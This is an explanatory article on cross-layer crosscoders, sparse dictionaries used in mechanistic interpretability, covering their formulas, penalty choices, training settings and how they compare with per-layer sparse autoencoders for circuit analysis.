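# Cross-layer crosscoders, acausal and causal, and their use in circuit analysis

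## Background: layers, features and the problem of duplicates

A cross-layer crosscoder is a sparse dictionary for studying what happens inside a language model. It is a large set of learned directions, of which only a few are active on any piece of text. Each entry can stand for the same feature at many layers of the model, whereas an older dictionary describes a single layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic that they asked readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. In the basic version, called acausal, each entry reads every layer at once. In causal versions, each entry reads at one point in the model and reconstructs either that point and later ones, or only later ones.

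Cross-layer crosscoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of this work involves finding circuits, small graphs that show which features in a model give rise to which others. Giving each layer its own dictionary of features causes problems for these graphs because of how a language model's layers pass information to one another.

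### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network of neurons with a nonlinearity, works on each position separately. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, then

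x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and the next layer starts from x″. (The attention term also depends on the streams at earlier positions.) Some models, the much-studied Pythia family among them, run the two parts side by side, but both still add their output to the stream.

Since layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers wrote. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that any layer can therefore read directly what any earlier layer wrote, and that information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by writing the negative of what they read.

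### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

Models appear to have more features than their vectors have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, named this superposition and studied it in small networks. The feature directions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap, and a readout along one direction also picks up a little of the signal from others, which is called interference. Interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because few then occur on the same input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition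 in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. If one feature pushes the number up and the other down, the sign shows which is present unless both occur together. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero) recovers both almost perfectly. Every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

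In such a network a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, so researchers look for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from the activations of one layer:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ its reconstruction. The vector z holds one number per latent, a latent being one unit of the dictionary that ideally matches one feature. Row i of the matrix E is the latent's encoder vector eᵢ, the direction it reads, and column i of D is its decoder vector dᵢ, the direction it writes. The vectors b and c are constant offsets. Training minimises

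‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them. L0, the average number of latents active on a token, measures sparsity. The reconstruction is never exact. The SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained on the small model Pythia-70M for *Sparse Feature Circuits* had 64 latents for every dimension of the stream, but their errors still accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

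A transcoder uses the same two formulas with a different target. It reads x′, the input of an MLP, and its output has to match MLP(x′). An SAE describes what a layer contains, while a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation using parts that a person may be able to interpret. The change of target does not seem to make the latents harder to interpret, though the evidence here is a small sample from one layer of one model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which was which, and found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

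### What an edge between two features means

A circuit is a part of a model's computation that accounts for most of some behaviour. In a circuit of features, each node is a latent at a particular token position, and an edge from one latent to another is a claim that the first latent's activity contributes to the second's.

Marks and colleagues base such claims on interventions. They take a pair of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", run the model on the first, and ask how much its preference between "is" and "are" would shift if one latent took the value it has on the second. If the shift is large, the latent stays in the circuit. They test edges in a similar way. Because a model has far too many latents to test one by one, they estimate most of these effects from gradients.

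With transcoders, part of the work reduces to arithmetic. Take latent i in an early layer and latent j in a later one. The activation of j depends on the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream, eⱼ · x′. The stream is a sum, and one term of that sum is what latent i wrote, namely zᵢdᵢ. So the contribution of i to j, before the ReLU, is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

This quantity, called an attribution, is the part of one latent's activation that an analyst assigns to an earlier latent. If latent i has activation 4 and the dot product is 0.5, latent i contributes 2. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the activation zᵢ changes with the input, whereas the dot product depends only on the weights and is the same for every input.

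SAEs placed before and after an MLP do not allow this separation, because one latent affects the other through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the strength of the effect varies from input to input. Suppose an intervention on one sentence shows that a latent for Polish surnames drives some later latent. This does not show whether English surnames would also drive it, or whether Polish surnames would still drive it in another sentence. The transcoder's dot products show both directly, at least for the path that runs straight through the residual stream. Paths through attention heads need a further formula, which includes how strongly the head attends from one token to the other.

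All of this assumes that latent i writes to the stream before latent j reads from it. When each dictionary covers one layer, the order of the layers determines which latent comes first.

The size of a circuit also matters because somebody has to work out what each node means, and superfluous nodes add to that work. In tests on subject–verb agreement by Marks and colleagues, circuits of SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison slightly favours the SAEs, because their circuits also contain nodes for reconstruction error, each of which is a whole vector. Even so, to label a circuit by hand, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and that circuit recovered only about a fifth of the performance.

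### One computation split between two layers

Lindsey and colleagues gave two reasons for letting one latent span several layers. One starts from the observation that successive layers need not do successive things. Leave attention aside, and write M₁ and M₂ for the MLPs of two neighbouring layers and x₀ for the stream before them. After both, the stream is

x₂ = x₀ + M₁(x₀) + M₂(x₀ + M₁(x₀))

Both MLPs receive x₀ and add their outputs to the same total. They are sequential only because M₂ also receives M₁(x₀) as part of its input. When that extra term has little effect on the relevant neurons, M₂(x₀ + M₁(x₀)) is close to M₂(x₀), and the two layers behave like two halves of one wide layer. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as "almost parallel branches", with one additional edge through which the earlier layer can influence the later one.

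The branches can then split the work of computing a feature that takes only one step. For example, suppose the model needs a feature c. A neuron in the first layer fires on c and on an unrelated feature p, and a neuron in the second layer fires on c and on another unrelated feature q. When either neuron fires, it adds ½ along the direction for c. The residual stream therefore has 1 along that direction when c is present, and ½ when only p or only q is present. A later layer with a threshold between those values detects c correctly, except when p and q happen to occur together, which is rare if both are sparse.

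A dictionary trained on the first neuron's output alone cannot separate c from p, because the output is the same for both. A dictionary trained on the two outputs together receives three different patterns: (½, ½) for c, (½, 0) for p and (0, ½) for q. The feature is represented only by the two layers together.

This is cross-layer superposition, the hypothesis that several layers, acting almost in parallel, jointly build one feature. Ordinary superposition already implies that most features correspond to combinations of neurons, and this hypothesis extends the idea to layers. Lindsey and colleagues think it natural wherever a model has more layers than a computation has steps, and they note that researchers already apply dictionary learning jointly to networks with literal parallel branches. The idea predates their note. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with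 Multi-Layer SAEs*, attribute to Chris Olah and other Anthropic researchers the belief that models may encode some concepts through simultaneous activity in several layers. But the redrawn graph shows only that a transformer could work this way, and how often trained transformers do is an empirical question.

### One feature at many layers

Sharing latents is also useful without that hypothesis, because a feature that one layer writes into the residual stream may stay there, and a separate SAE at each later layer will then learn it again. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish persistence from joint formation, since a feature can last through many layers even if a single layer produced all of it.

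Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the cost with a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are in the stream by layer L. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, say by a logical "and", to form feature 3. All three features are still present at layer L+4. An analyst who trains one SAE per layer gets a latent for every feature at every layer where it occurs, and has to connect them:

| Feature | Layers where it is present | Latents from separate SAEs | Arrows from the feature to its own later copies | Arrows from features 1 and 2 |
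|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L to L+4 | 5 | 4 | – |
| 2 | L to L+4 | 5 | 4 | – |
| 3 | L+2 to L+4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 13 | 10 | 4 |

The graph has 13 nodes and 14 arrows. Ten of the arrows just connect a feature at one layer to the same feature at the next. The other four show features 1 and 2 combining into feature 3, with one pair of arrows for each of the two layers that compute the "and". If latents are shared across layers, the ideal graph has three nodes, with an arrow from each of features 1 and 2 to feature 3. Both reasons for sharing apply here, since feature 3 forms in two layers and then persists, and the shared graph needs only one node for it. However, Lindsey and colleagues expect this simplification only from an architecture in which each latent reads the stream at a single layer and writes to layers downstream. The acausal crosscoder does not work this way. They also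 warn that the shorter causal description probably differs from the causal structure of the underlying model.

Duplicates are hard to merge after training. Lawson and colleagues observe that automatically matching latents between SAEs from different layers is not straightforward, which may complicate circuit analysis. Clustering latents that fire on the same tokens could work in theory, but Lindsey and colleagues expect problems because SAE training is random and two dictionaries can end up with different features. Duplicates also take up space in dictionaries that are already too small. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah discussed an SAE that had resolved 13 million features of Claude. It had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, yet Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, so he guessed that the model had at least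 a hundred times as many features.

Earlier work had already used one dictionary to follow features through a model. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted a single dictionary to all layers of the 12-layer language model BERT, and Lawson and colleagues later trained a single SAE on all layers of several newer models. Both methods gave each feature one fixed direction. On any given token, many of the SAE's latents were active at only one layer, although Lawson and colleagues had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on through the later ones. A crosscoder lets a feature's direction change between layers, because each latent has a single activation but separate encoder and decoder vectors for every layer.

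## The acausal crosscoder: one latent for many layers

At each token position, an acausal crosscoder computes a single set of latent activations from all the layers it covers and reconstructs every layer from that set. The causal forms that Lindsey and colleagues describe use only some of the same parts.

### One activation, many vectors

Let xˡ be the activation vector at layer l. Latent i has an encoder vector eᵢˡ and a decoder vector dᵢˡ for each layer that the crosscoder covers, and its activation is

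zᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ eᵢˡ · xˡ + bᵢ)

The encoder computes one dot product per layer, sums them, adds the bias bᵢ, and applies the ReLU once to the result. A latent can therefore respond to a pattern that no single layer contains. In the earlier example, both layers write ½ for feature c, but only one layer does for p or q. A latent that reads both outputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −½ has activation ½ when c is present, and 0 when only p or only q is present.

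The reconstruction of layer l is

x̂ˡ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢˡ + cˡ

The same zᵢ appears in the formula for every layer, and only the decoder vectors and the offset cˡ differ. A latent's decoder vectors can vary across layers in both length and direction. If its decoder vector has norm 1 at layer 6 and norm 0.2 at layer 10, its contribution is five times as large at layer 6 as at layer 10 on every token where it is active. Researchers often interpret these norms as showing where in the model a feature is present.

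A latent's profile across layers is the same for every token. But a feature might appear at layer 3 on some texts and only at layer 8 on others, where recognising it takes more computation. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues could represent this with one latent that activates at different layers on different texts. A crosscoder latent has a single activation for all layers, so the crosscoder must either represent an average of the two cases or use a separate latent for each.

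A crosscoder is nearly the same as an SAE on one very long vector. If we join the activations of 18 layers end to end, the encoder's sum over layers becomes a single dot product. A comment under *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, a post that released a crosscoder for two versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model, explains the method this way and leaves aside some "minor additional details". But when the parts of the vector are layers, it matters how we scale the layers relative to one another and how we measure the size of a latent that writes to many of them.

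### The loss

Training minimises

Σₗ ‖xˡ − x̂ˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖)

The first term adds up the squared reconstruction errors of all layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, and it differs from the SAE penalty given earlier by the factor in brackets, the sum of the latent's decoder norms. Without such a factor, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty in half. (An SAE with the simpler penalty needs a separate rule that limits the length of its decoder vectors.)

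Lindsey and colleagues describe the penalty as an approximate count of latent-layer pairs. A latent that is active on a token and writes equally to five layers adds about five times as much to the penalty as one that writes to a single layer. The offsets cˡ are not penalised. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a study of how much of a model's behaviour crosscoder latents explain, set the offsets to zero so that every part of the reconstruction would belong to some latent. It found that this had no meaningful effect on performance.

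*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first term is a sum of separate errors, one for each layer. In this term, only the shared activation links a latent's vectors at one layer to its vectors at the next. In principle, a latent could stand for one property at layer 5 and a different one at layer 12, as long as the two properties occur on the same tokens. So for a crosscoder, "the same feature" means whatever is active on the same tokens.

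### Why each layer needs its own scale

Residual stream vectors usually get longer as layers add to them. If the vectors at a late layer are ten times as long as those at an early one, a 10 percent error adds a hundred times as much to the loss at the late layer. Training would reduce the total loss fastest by reconstructing the late layers well and the early ones badly. The encoder has a similar problem, since a layer with large activations contributes large dot products that can outweigh the rest of the sum.

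Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalise each layer's activations separately before training, so that every layer contributes comparably to the loss. A simple way to do this is to divide each layer's vectors by their average length. This also makes decoder norms comparable across layers, because a norm of 1 is then the same fraction of a typical vector at every layer. In raw units, a latent's decoder norms could rise with depth just because the activations in the residual stream do.

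Dividing by an average does not help with individual tokens whose activation vectors are far longer than the rest. The first token of a text often has such a vector, and *Open Source Replication* left it out of the training data because it might destabilise training or use up latents.

### Adding up norms, or taking their length

The penalty needs one number for a latent's size over all layers. Lindsey and colleagues add the decoder norms together, a choice they call the L1 norm of the norms. They admit that another choice looks more natural, which is to join the decoder vectors end to end and take the length of the result:

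√(Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖²)

This is the L2 norm of the norms, and it is what an SAE on the long joined vector would use. The two agree for a latent that writes to one layer and come apart as soon as it writes to more:

| Latents | Sum of norms | L2 norm of norms |
|---|---|---|
| One latent with norm 1 at one layer | 1 | 1 |
| One latent with norm 1 at each of four layers | 4 | 2 |
| Four latents, each with norm 1 at a different layer | 4 | 4 |

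With the sum, one latent for four layers has the same penalty as four latents for one layer each, so sharing is worthwhile only because it frees three latents for other features. With the L2 norm, sharing halves the penalty, and each further layer adds less than the one before. The second layer adds 0.41 and the fourth adds 0.27. The L2 norm therefore favors latents that spread over many layers.

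Lindsey and colleagues gave two reasons for using the sum. First, it makes a crosscoder's loss comparable to the total loss of a set of separate SAEs, which amounts to a crosscoder in which each latent writes to a single layer. With the L2 norm, a crosscoder would get a lower loss by spreading its latents across layers, even if it reconstructed nothing better. Second, the sum brings out layer-specific latents. They inferred this from experiments comparing two models, where the sum produced a mixture of shared and model-specific latents and the L2 norm produced almost only shared ones.

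They also noted that the L2 norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model. They suggested it may be preferable when neither layer-specific latents nor comparison with SAEs matters. All their reported experiments used the sum.

A small calculation shows where the layer-specific latents come from. Suppose a latent has activation 1 whenever its feature is present, no other latent overlaps with it, and the feature's true strength is 1 at one layer and 0.15 at another. Let λ be 0.4. With the sum, the decoder norm w at a layer where the true strength is s minimises

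(s − w)² + λw

and the answer is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty takes 0.2 off each norm, which leaves 0.8 at the first layer and 0 at the second. With the L2 norm, both shrink by the same proportion, about 20 percent, to 0.80 and 0.12. The sum therefore removes a latent entirely from any layer where its feature is weak. This makes for tidier profiles, but a norm of zero then no longer shows that the feature is absent.

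### Which layers a latent reads and which it writes

The formulas do not require a latent to use every layer. If training holds some encoder vectors at zero, the latent cannot read those layers, and if it holds some decoder vectors at zero, the latent does not help to reconstruct them. Lindsey and colleagues treat SAEs and transcoders as special cases of crosscoders on this basis, and their causal versions fit into the same scheme:

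| Dictionary | Each latent reads | Each latent reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | one layer | the same layer |
| Transcoder | the input of one MLP | the output of that MLP |
| Acausal crosscoder | all chosen layers | all chosen layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal crosscoder | one layer | only activations computed after the point it reads, such as the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones |

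Each latent can also be restricted to nearby layers. Lindsey and colleagues tried "convolutional" crosscoders, in which each latent reads and reconstructs a window of K neighbouring layers. A window of one layer gives a set of ordinary SAEs, and a window as deep as the model gives the full acausal crosscoder.

A crosscoder can also use activations from points within layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* used 17 points in one small model, before and after the attention and MLP parts. If the target is, for example, MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, the latents represent what each layer adds rather than the running total. To compare models, researchers use a version with models in place of layers, so that each latent has one decoder vector per model.

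Later work uses the word "causal" inconsistently. Barez and colleagues' survey calls a crosscoder causal if it reads only from the current layer and earlier ones, which would let a latent read several layers at once and also reconstruct a layer that it reads. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reserves the term for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones, and treats them as a generalisation of transcoders. A latent that reads layer 5 and reconstructs layers 5 to 18 does not fit this stricter definition, because it reconstructs the layer it reads, but it is causal by the survey's definition and weakly causal in Lindsey and colleagues' terms. All three works consistently use "acausal" for crosscoders that read and reconstruct the same set of layers.

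### Training without the L1 penalty

In more recent work, researchers often drop the penalty and set the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the K highest-ranking latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK pools a batch of n tokens and keeps the nK highest-ranking activations in the whole batch, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. Training then only minimises reconstruction error. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the ranking, so that the result for one token does not depend on the other tokens in the batch. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also mentions tanh-based penalties, which level off for strong activations, as a more effective alternative to L1.

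The best evidence for the change comes from crosscoders that compare models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One crosscoder used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, and both had about 100 latents active per token. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents had a decoder norm close to zero for the original model, which suggested that they represented features only the chat model had.

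To check this, Minder and colleagues took each such latent's direction in the chat model and measured how much of it they needed to explain the original model's activations, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Most of the supposedly specific latents failed the test, in one of two ways:

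- The feature was present in the original model, but the penalty had reduced its decoder vector there to zero, as in the calculation above. The missing part then turned up in the reconstruction error.
- The crosscoder had split a shared feature into separate latents for the two models. Minder and colleagues found pairs in which the two directions were identical. The sum of norms allows this because, as in the table of norms, separate latents cost no more than a shared one.

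The BatchTopK crosscoder showed very little of either problem. This weakens part of Lindsey and colleagues' second reason for the sum, since many of the specific latents that the sum brought out in this setting were artifacts of the penalty. Minder and colleagues tested two models at one layer, so their figures don't show how often the same happens between layers of one model. But the loss has the same form in both cases, and features do vary in strength across layers, so a zero in an L1 crosscoder's profile is weak evidence that a feature has disappeared.

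BatchTopK still requires a choice between the two norms, because it cannot rank latents by activation alone. If it did, doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder vectors could raise its rank without changing its output. Minder and colleagues multiply each activation by the sum of the latent's decoder norms across layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which selects latents in a dictionary that predicts the outputs of later layers, uses the L2 norm of the concatenated decoder vectors instead. The sum favors latents that write to many layers more than the L2 norm does. For example, if one latent has activation 3 and a decoder norm of 1 at a single layer, and another has activation 1 and a decoder norm of 1 at each of four layers, the sum ranks the second higher, with scores of 3 and 4, while the L2 norm ranks the first higher, with scores of 3 and 2.

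The two norms have the opposite effect here from the one they had in the penalty, because a large value now counts in a latent's favour. The sum therefore helps latents that cover many layers. The L2 norm also has its own justification. If latents do not overlap, the square of a latent's score is the amount by which it reduces the total squared error. With either norm, a latent takes up one of the K places however many layers it covers, which gives sharing across layers an advantage it did not have under the summed penalty.

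### Sizes and settings

Most published acausal crosscoders are small. Demou and colleagues used 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token, for eight middle layers in each of four models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. They trained on 500 million tokens, or 300 million for GPT-2 Small. *Interactions between crosscoder features* used 1,536 latents for its 17 points in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model that writes simple stories, and each training run took less than three hours on one GPU. Crosscoders for comparing models have similar settings. *Open Source Replication* used 16,384 latents and 400 million activations. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which compares up to three models at a middle layer, used 400 million tokens and BatchTopK with 50 latents per token.

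The usual measure of an SAE's size, latents per dimension of the stream, makes these dictionaries look larger than they are. Gemma 2 2B has a stream of 2,304 dimensions, so 16,384 latents come to about seven per dimension. But the crosscoder has to reconstruct eight such vectors, or 18,432 numbers, which is more than its number of latents. In the TinyStories experiment, there are 8.5 numbers to reconstruct for every latent. Much of what a crosscoder reconstructs is repeated, because neighbouring layers hold nearly the same stream. Even so, these dictionaries are small compared with the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, which had 64 latents per dimension for a single layer.

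An acausal crosscoder is large because each latent needs an encoder and a decoder vector at every layer. With F latents, L layers and a stream of d dimensions, it has about 2FLd weights, as many as L separate SAEs with F latents each. Demou and colleagues' Gemma crosscoder has about 604 million weights, although the Gemma model has only about two billion parameters.

There is little systematic evidence on how to choose the other settings. *Open Source Replication* used an L1 coefficient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.00005, both untuned defaults from experience with SAEs. One contributor had found that crosscoders across layers, as opposed to crosscoders across models, were "quite sensitive" to the initial norm of the decoder vectors. The post used a norm of 0.08 and recommended more careful tuning. One possible reason is that the summed penalty grows with the number of layers. A latent that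 starts with norm 0.08 at each of 18 layers has a total of 1.44, compared with 0.16 when comparing two models. Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK with a learning rate six times as high. They trained each variant only once per model, so their results do not show how much two runs with the same settings would differ.

Demou and colleagues also changed the training procedure to make latents use more layers. By zeroing one layer's input at a time, they found that the average latent's activation in a standard crosscoder depended on only about two of the eight layers, even though its decoder norms were spread over nearly all of them. Their method, layer masking, sets each layer's input to zero at random with a small probability, usually 5 percent, but still trains the crosscoder to reconstruct the original activations at every layer. A latent that depends on a single layer then fails whenever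 that layer is masked.

Masking helped a standard crosscoder only when combined with a second change. This change builds the encoder and decoder vectors of all layers from a common set of smaller factors, so that an adjustment at one layer carries over to the others. On Pythia-410M, the combination roughly doubled the number of layers that a latent depended on. Raising the masking probability to 10 percent increased that number further, to about four, but made individual latents worse at picking out texts of a given category, such as a language or a news topic. The average score on that test fell by up to 14 points out of 100 compared with no masking.

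## How many latents a whole model needs

If many features last through several layers, one shared dictionary should describe a model with fewer latents than a separate SAE for every layer. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues trained one acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a language model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. Both used the same fixed L1 coefficient, and the summed penalty makes their losses comparable. Lindsey and colleagues call their note preliminary, and this experiment covers a single model, but a September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues still reports the result.

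More latents and longer training both improve a dictionary, but both use compute. So for each compute budget, Lindsey and colleagues varied the numbers of latents and training steps to find the best size. They then compared the two methods by loss at a given total number of latents, by loss at a given amount of training compute, and by the trade-off between reconstruction error and L0, with L0 summed over the whole model.

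### What a shared latent costs to train

The cost of training on one token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, and a crosscoder has as many weights as a full set of SAEs that each have its number of latents. For 18 layers and the same number of training tokens, this gives:

| Dictionaries | Latents in all | Encoder and decoder vectors | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder with 10,000 latents | 10,000 | 360,000 | 18 |
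| 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each | 180,000 | 360,000 | 18 |
| 18 SAEs with about 556 latents each | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 |

A crosscoder with 10,000 latents therefore takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 180,000 latents in total. It is worth that compute only if each shared latent replaces many SAE latents.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that much of the structure in different layers is redundant, meaning linearly correlated. The crosscoder represents that structure once and has latents left over for other features. But this compares the first and third rows of the table, where the crosscoder has 18 times the compute. With equal compute, the SAEs did better, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

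These figures give an estimate of how many SAE latents one shared latent replaces. If both methods train for the same number of steps, a crosscoder that uses twice as much compute as the SAEs has one ninth as many latents. So 10,000 shared latents would match about 90,000 SAE latents, or 5,000 per layer. If every feature were present at all 18 layers and the crosscoder merged the copies perfectly, 10,000 shared latents would match 180,000 SAE latents, and the two methods would need the same compute. The estimate is approximate because the best number of steps may differ between the methods.

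The rate may also differ in other models. Lawson and colleagues found that in larger transformers, adjacent layers have more similar activation vectors and multi-layer SAE latents are active at more layers. This suggests that larger models have more redundancy for a shared dictionary to remove.

### Counting a latent once or at every layer

The crosscoder's advantage was much clearer on the third measure. Lindsey and colleagues took the dictionaries with the best training loss at each compute budget and compared their squared error with the number of latents active on a token. For the SAEs, they added up the active latents of all 18. The crosscoder reached a given error with far fewer active latents than the SAEs.

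The results differ because L0 counts active latents, while the sparsity penalty in the loss counts pairs of a latent and a layer. If a feature is present at ten layers, ten SAEs each have an active latent for it, which adds ten to their summed L0. The crosscoder has one active latent for the same feature, which adds one. The sparsity penalty is about the same for both.

For example, suppose that on some token each of the 18 layers contains 50 features, and each feature lasts for nine layers. There are 900 feature-layer pairs but only 100 different features, so the SAEs have 900 active latents in total and an ideal crosscoder has 100. This makes the crosscoder's description of the whole model nine times as sparse. Its description of any single layer is no sparser, because 50 of its latents write to the stream there, the same number as are active in that layer's SAE.

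Which count matters depends on the purpose. Sharing latents across layers helps little if a researcher wants to study or change a single layer. It is more useful in circuit analysis, where a researcher has to interpret every node and would much rather have 100 nodes than 900, as long as one shared latent can legitimately be treated as one node.

The same distinction explains an apparent conflict with Lindsey and colleagues' results. Demou and colleagues found that their eight-layer crosscoders reconstructed activations worse than per-layer SAEs with the same settings in all four models they tried. In Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder's squared error was about twice as large. But the crosscoder had 64 active latents for all eight layers together, while the SAEs had 64 at each layer, or 512 in total. The SAEs also had eight times as many latents overall. This is close to a comparison at equal training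 compute, where Lindsey and colleagues also found that SAEs do better.

### Windows of neighbouring layers

Lindsey and colleagues hoped that the windowed crosscoders described earlier would keep most of the benefit of sharing latents across layers while using fewer parameters per latent. A latent with a window of K layers needs only K encoder and K decoder vectors. In an 18-layer model, 30,000 latents with six-layer windows therefore have about as many parameters as 10,000 latents that cover every layer. If most features lasted for six layers or fewer, six-layer windows would capture almost all of the redundancy with a third of the parameters per latent. The loss would then fall quickly as the window grew to six layers, and slowly after that.

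Lindsey and colleagues found no favourable window size between one layer and the full depth of the model. The loss changed roughly linearly as the window grew, and a windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full-depth crosscoder that used the same compute. They consider this consistent with the decoder norms of the full crosscoder, where some latents are confined to a few layers and many others extend over most of the model. Weakly causal crosscoders, which save compute by reading only one layer, also fell between separate SAEs and the acausal crosscoder in efficiency.

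### Fewer latents and fewer features

A crosscoder needs fewer latents than a set of SAEs for the same loss, but we can't infer from this how many features the model has. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training it, and the latents change with the size. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's earlier work on SAEs. An SAE with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, an SAE with 4 million had two, and an SAE with 34 million had eleven. All three were trained on the same model, so at most one of these counts could be the number of San Francisco features in it.

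Extra latents do not always make finer distinctions either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* also examined five latents from one SAE, all with descriptions that referred broadly to coffee. If the SAE had split coffee into more specific features, each latent should respond most strongly to words that fit its own description. The researchers tested words chosen for each description but could not tell the latents apart by their responses.

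Some latents do recur when the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs of different sizes and counted a latent as recurring if the larger dictionaries contained a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to its own was at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) By this test, 59 percent of the latents in an SAE with 512 latents recurred, compared with 73 percent in one with 4,096 and 49 percent in one with 32,768. In versions of these SAEs with 128 active latents per token, the shares fell to 43, 59 and 39 percent. Many latents are therefore fairly stable, but a large minority, and sometimes a majority, depend on the settings.

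The choice of sparsity penalty and its strength also affect how many latents a crosscoder's layers share. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained crosscoders with 8,192 latents on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B and counted the latents that wrote almost entirely to one layer. With the summed penalty of Lindsey and colleagues, these made up 28 percent of latents at the weakest setting and about 1 percent at a setting ten times as strong. With the L2 norm, there were none. The weakest setting was hardly sparse, with about 2,700 latents active per token compared with 63 at the strongest, and each setting had only one training run. Still, depending on the penalty, an analyst could conclude that two layers share nearly all of their features or only about three quarters. Lindsey and colleagues used one fixed coefficient in the 18-layer comparison.

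A better trade-off between error and L0 also does not prove that the latents are real features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could have one for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent but reveal nothing about the model's structure. A crosscoder with few latents in total is far from this extreme, which makes its result more meaningful. But the comparison directly supports only the claim that activations at different layers are redundant. It does not show that each shared latent is one feature of the model.

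Lindsey and colleagues did not systematically evaluate how interpretable the latents were. Their impression was that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents, and that crosscoder latents that peaked at a particular layer resembled those of an SAE trained on that layer.

### Merging duplicates afterwards

Training separate SAEs and then grouping the latents that represent the same feature might produce a short list of latents with less compute. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) did something similar. It measured how similar SAE latents in different layers were, partly by how often they were active together, and connected them in a graph. Some groups resembled logical "and" and "or" operations, while others consisted of one feature passing from layer to layer, probably through the residual stream. The paper concluded that these pass-through groups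 take up dictionary entries without adding new information.

Similar directions in neighbouring layers often have similar meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched SAE latents between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 and compared automatically written explanations of them. Their average similarity was 0.68 for the closest matches and 0.16 for the weakest. However, the closest matches were overwhelmingly latents for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt", which are probably the easiest features to follow. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matched latents between layers using only the SAEs' weights, found accurate matching harder when more than 100 latents were active.

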